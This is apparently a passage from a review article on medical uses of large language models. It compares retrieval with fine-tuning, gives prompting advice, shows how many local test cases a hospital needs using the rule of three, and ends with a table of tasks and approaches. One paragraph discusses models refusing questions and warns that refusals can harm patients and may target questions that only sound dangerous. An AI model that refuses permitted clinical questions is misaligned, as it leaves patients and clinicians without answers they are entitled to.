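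In other studies, retrieval worsened results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without it on 2,000 hospital cases. In a German emergency department, semantic search introduced formal errors into 23% of responses. Retrieval lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 7%, but raised it by 6% once researchers split the documents along their tables of contents and improved the search. Irrelevant or badly divided passages can evidently reduce a small model's accuracy.

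DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gained 16 points from the heart guideline, although Patel and colleagues, citing a study in radiation oncology, conclude that reasoning models gain little from retrieval. The gain probably depends less on the type of model than on whether the answer depends on a document that the model doesn't know well, because a model can't use reasoning to work out, for example, a threshold that a committee chose last year.

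The review also reports that systems combining methods got the best results on complex tasks. These systems were mostly tested on different tasks from the simpler systems, so their higher scores don't show that combining methods improved performance.

The survey's advice is therefore too broad, because a task's medical difficulty doesn't determine whether it needs fine-tuning. Difficult diagnoses from text can require none, while a medically easy task such as copying disease names in the way a dataset requires can need a great deal. Fine-tuning is most useful when a task has its own labels, kind of data or local outcomes to learn from. When a model lacks a guideline, retrieval is cheaper than fine-tuning and easier to update.

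### Getting more from a model without training it

A user can do retrieval manually by pasting the relevant passage into the prompt. For the woman on warfarin, the prompt would include the interaction entry from a drug reference, her medicine list and her latest clotting result. Judging by the failures of retrieval, a short, relevant passage is usually better than a large collection of documents.

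A model that retrieves the right passage still has to apply it to the patient. In Zhao and colleagues' test, ten systems each answered 311 to 318 of 319 guideline questions correctly. Given laboratory reports, they earned 77% of the points for spotting the relevant findings, but only about 16% for matching them to evidence and 16% for recommending next steps. The scoring was strict because responses had to name a supporting source, which the prompt didn't request. A user can ask the model which guideline it is applying and why it fits this patient, then check the source.

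NOHARM found that asking for a complete plan also helps general-purpose models. The prompt can list what the plan should cover, such as tests, treatment, warning signs and follow-up. A longer answer takes more time to check, so it's sensible to ask for the urgent actions first, though these studies didn't test that.

Repeating the question can reveal an unstable answer, and checking the answer with a strong model from another company can catch some omissions, but neither step shows that the answer is safe.

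The prompt should also let the model decline or ask for missing information. There is little evidence on how well this works. UpToDate's refusal rate of 19% doesn't show whether it declined the questions it would have got wrong, and a refusal can harm a patient if nobody else answers. A hospital should count refusals separately and check whether the model is declining questions that are actually dangerous rather than ones that only sound so.

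### How many cases a local test needs

Published scores may not carry over to another hospital. One fine-tuned system in Patel and colleagues' review identified strokes with 99.0% accuracy where its developers built it, but 95.5% and 79.1% in two outside groups of patients. A hospital needs to test a model on its own cases in each discipline where it plans to use the model.

Suppose that specialists check the model's answers to n cases and find no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%:

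(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Cases checked, no severe errors | Severe-error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The lowest rate of potential severe harm in NOHARM was 2.9%. A system with that rate would have a 41% chance of completing a 30-case trial without a severe error (0.971³⁰) and a 5% chance of completing a 100-case trial without one. A small pilot with no severe errors is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the specialists find one severe error in 100 cases, the true rate could be nearly 5%.

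The rule assumes that the cases are independent and typical of the hospital's work, and that the specialists notice every severe error. Ten rewordings of one case don't count as ten cases. If specialists catch only 80% of severe errors, finding none in 100 cases is compatible with a severe error rate of nearly 4%. The sample must also be large enough within each discipline, because 300 cases spread evenly over ten specialties leave only 30 in each. Few hospitals could check 300 cases in every specialty, so they should start where the model will be used for the most patients or could do the most harm, and repeat the test for each new model version.

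### Which approach suits which task

| Task | Approach with the best support | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and examination questions in text | A leading general-purpose model as it comes | Models may have seen the questions |
| Questions that depend on a new or local guideline | A general-purpose model with the relevant passage | Small tests, mostly at high risk of bias |
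| Clinicians' everyday questions | A general-purpose model or a clinical retrieval tool, with sources checked | Studies disagree on which is better |
| Management plans for individual patients | Either kind of system, asked for a complete plan if general-purpose, with a clinician deciding | Scores don't measure what happens to patients |
| Marking names and relations by fixed rules | Fine-tuning, though a few examples can be enough for some relations | Few tests of the newest general-purpose models |
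| Diagnosis and billing codes | Fine-tuning, or a general-purpose model choosing from a short list | Rare codes remain difficult |
| Predictions from tables of measurements | A conventional model trained on local outcomes | Results may not transfer between hospitals |
| Retinal photographs and tissue slides | A model trained on medical images | Mostly the developer's own tests |
| Advice that patients use on their own | No approach has good enough support | Trials used older models and invented cases |
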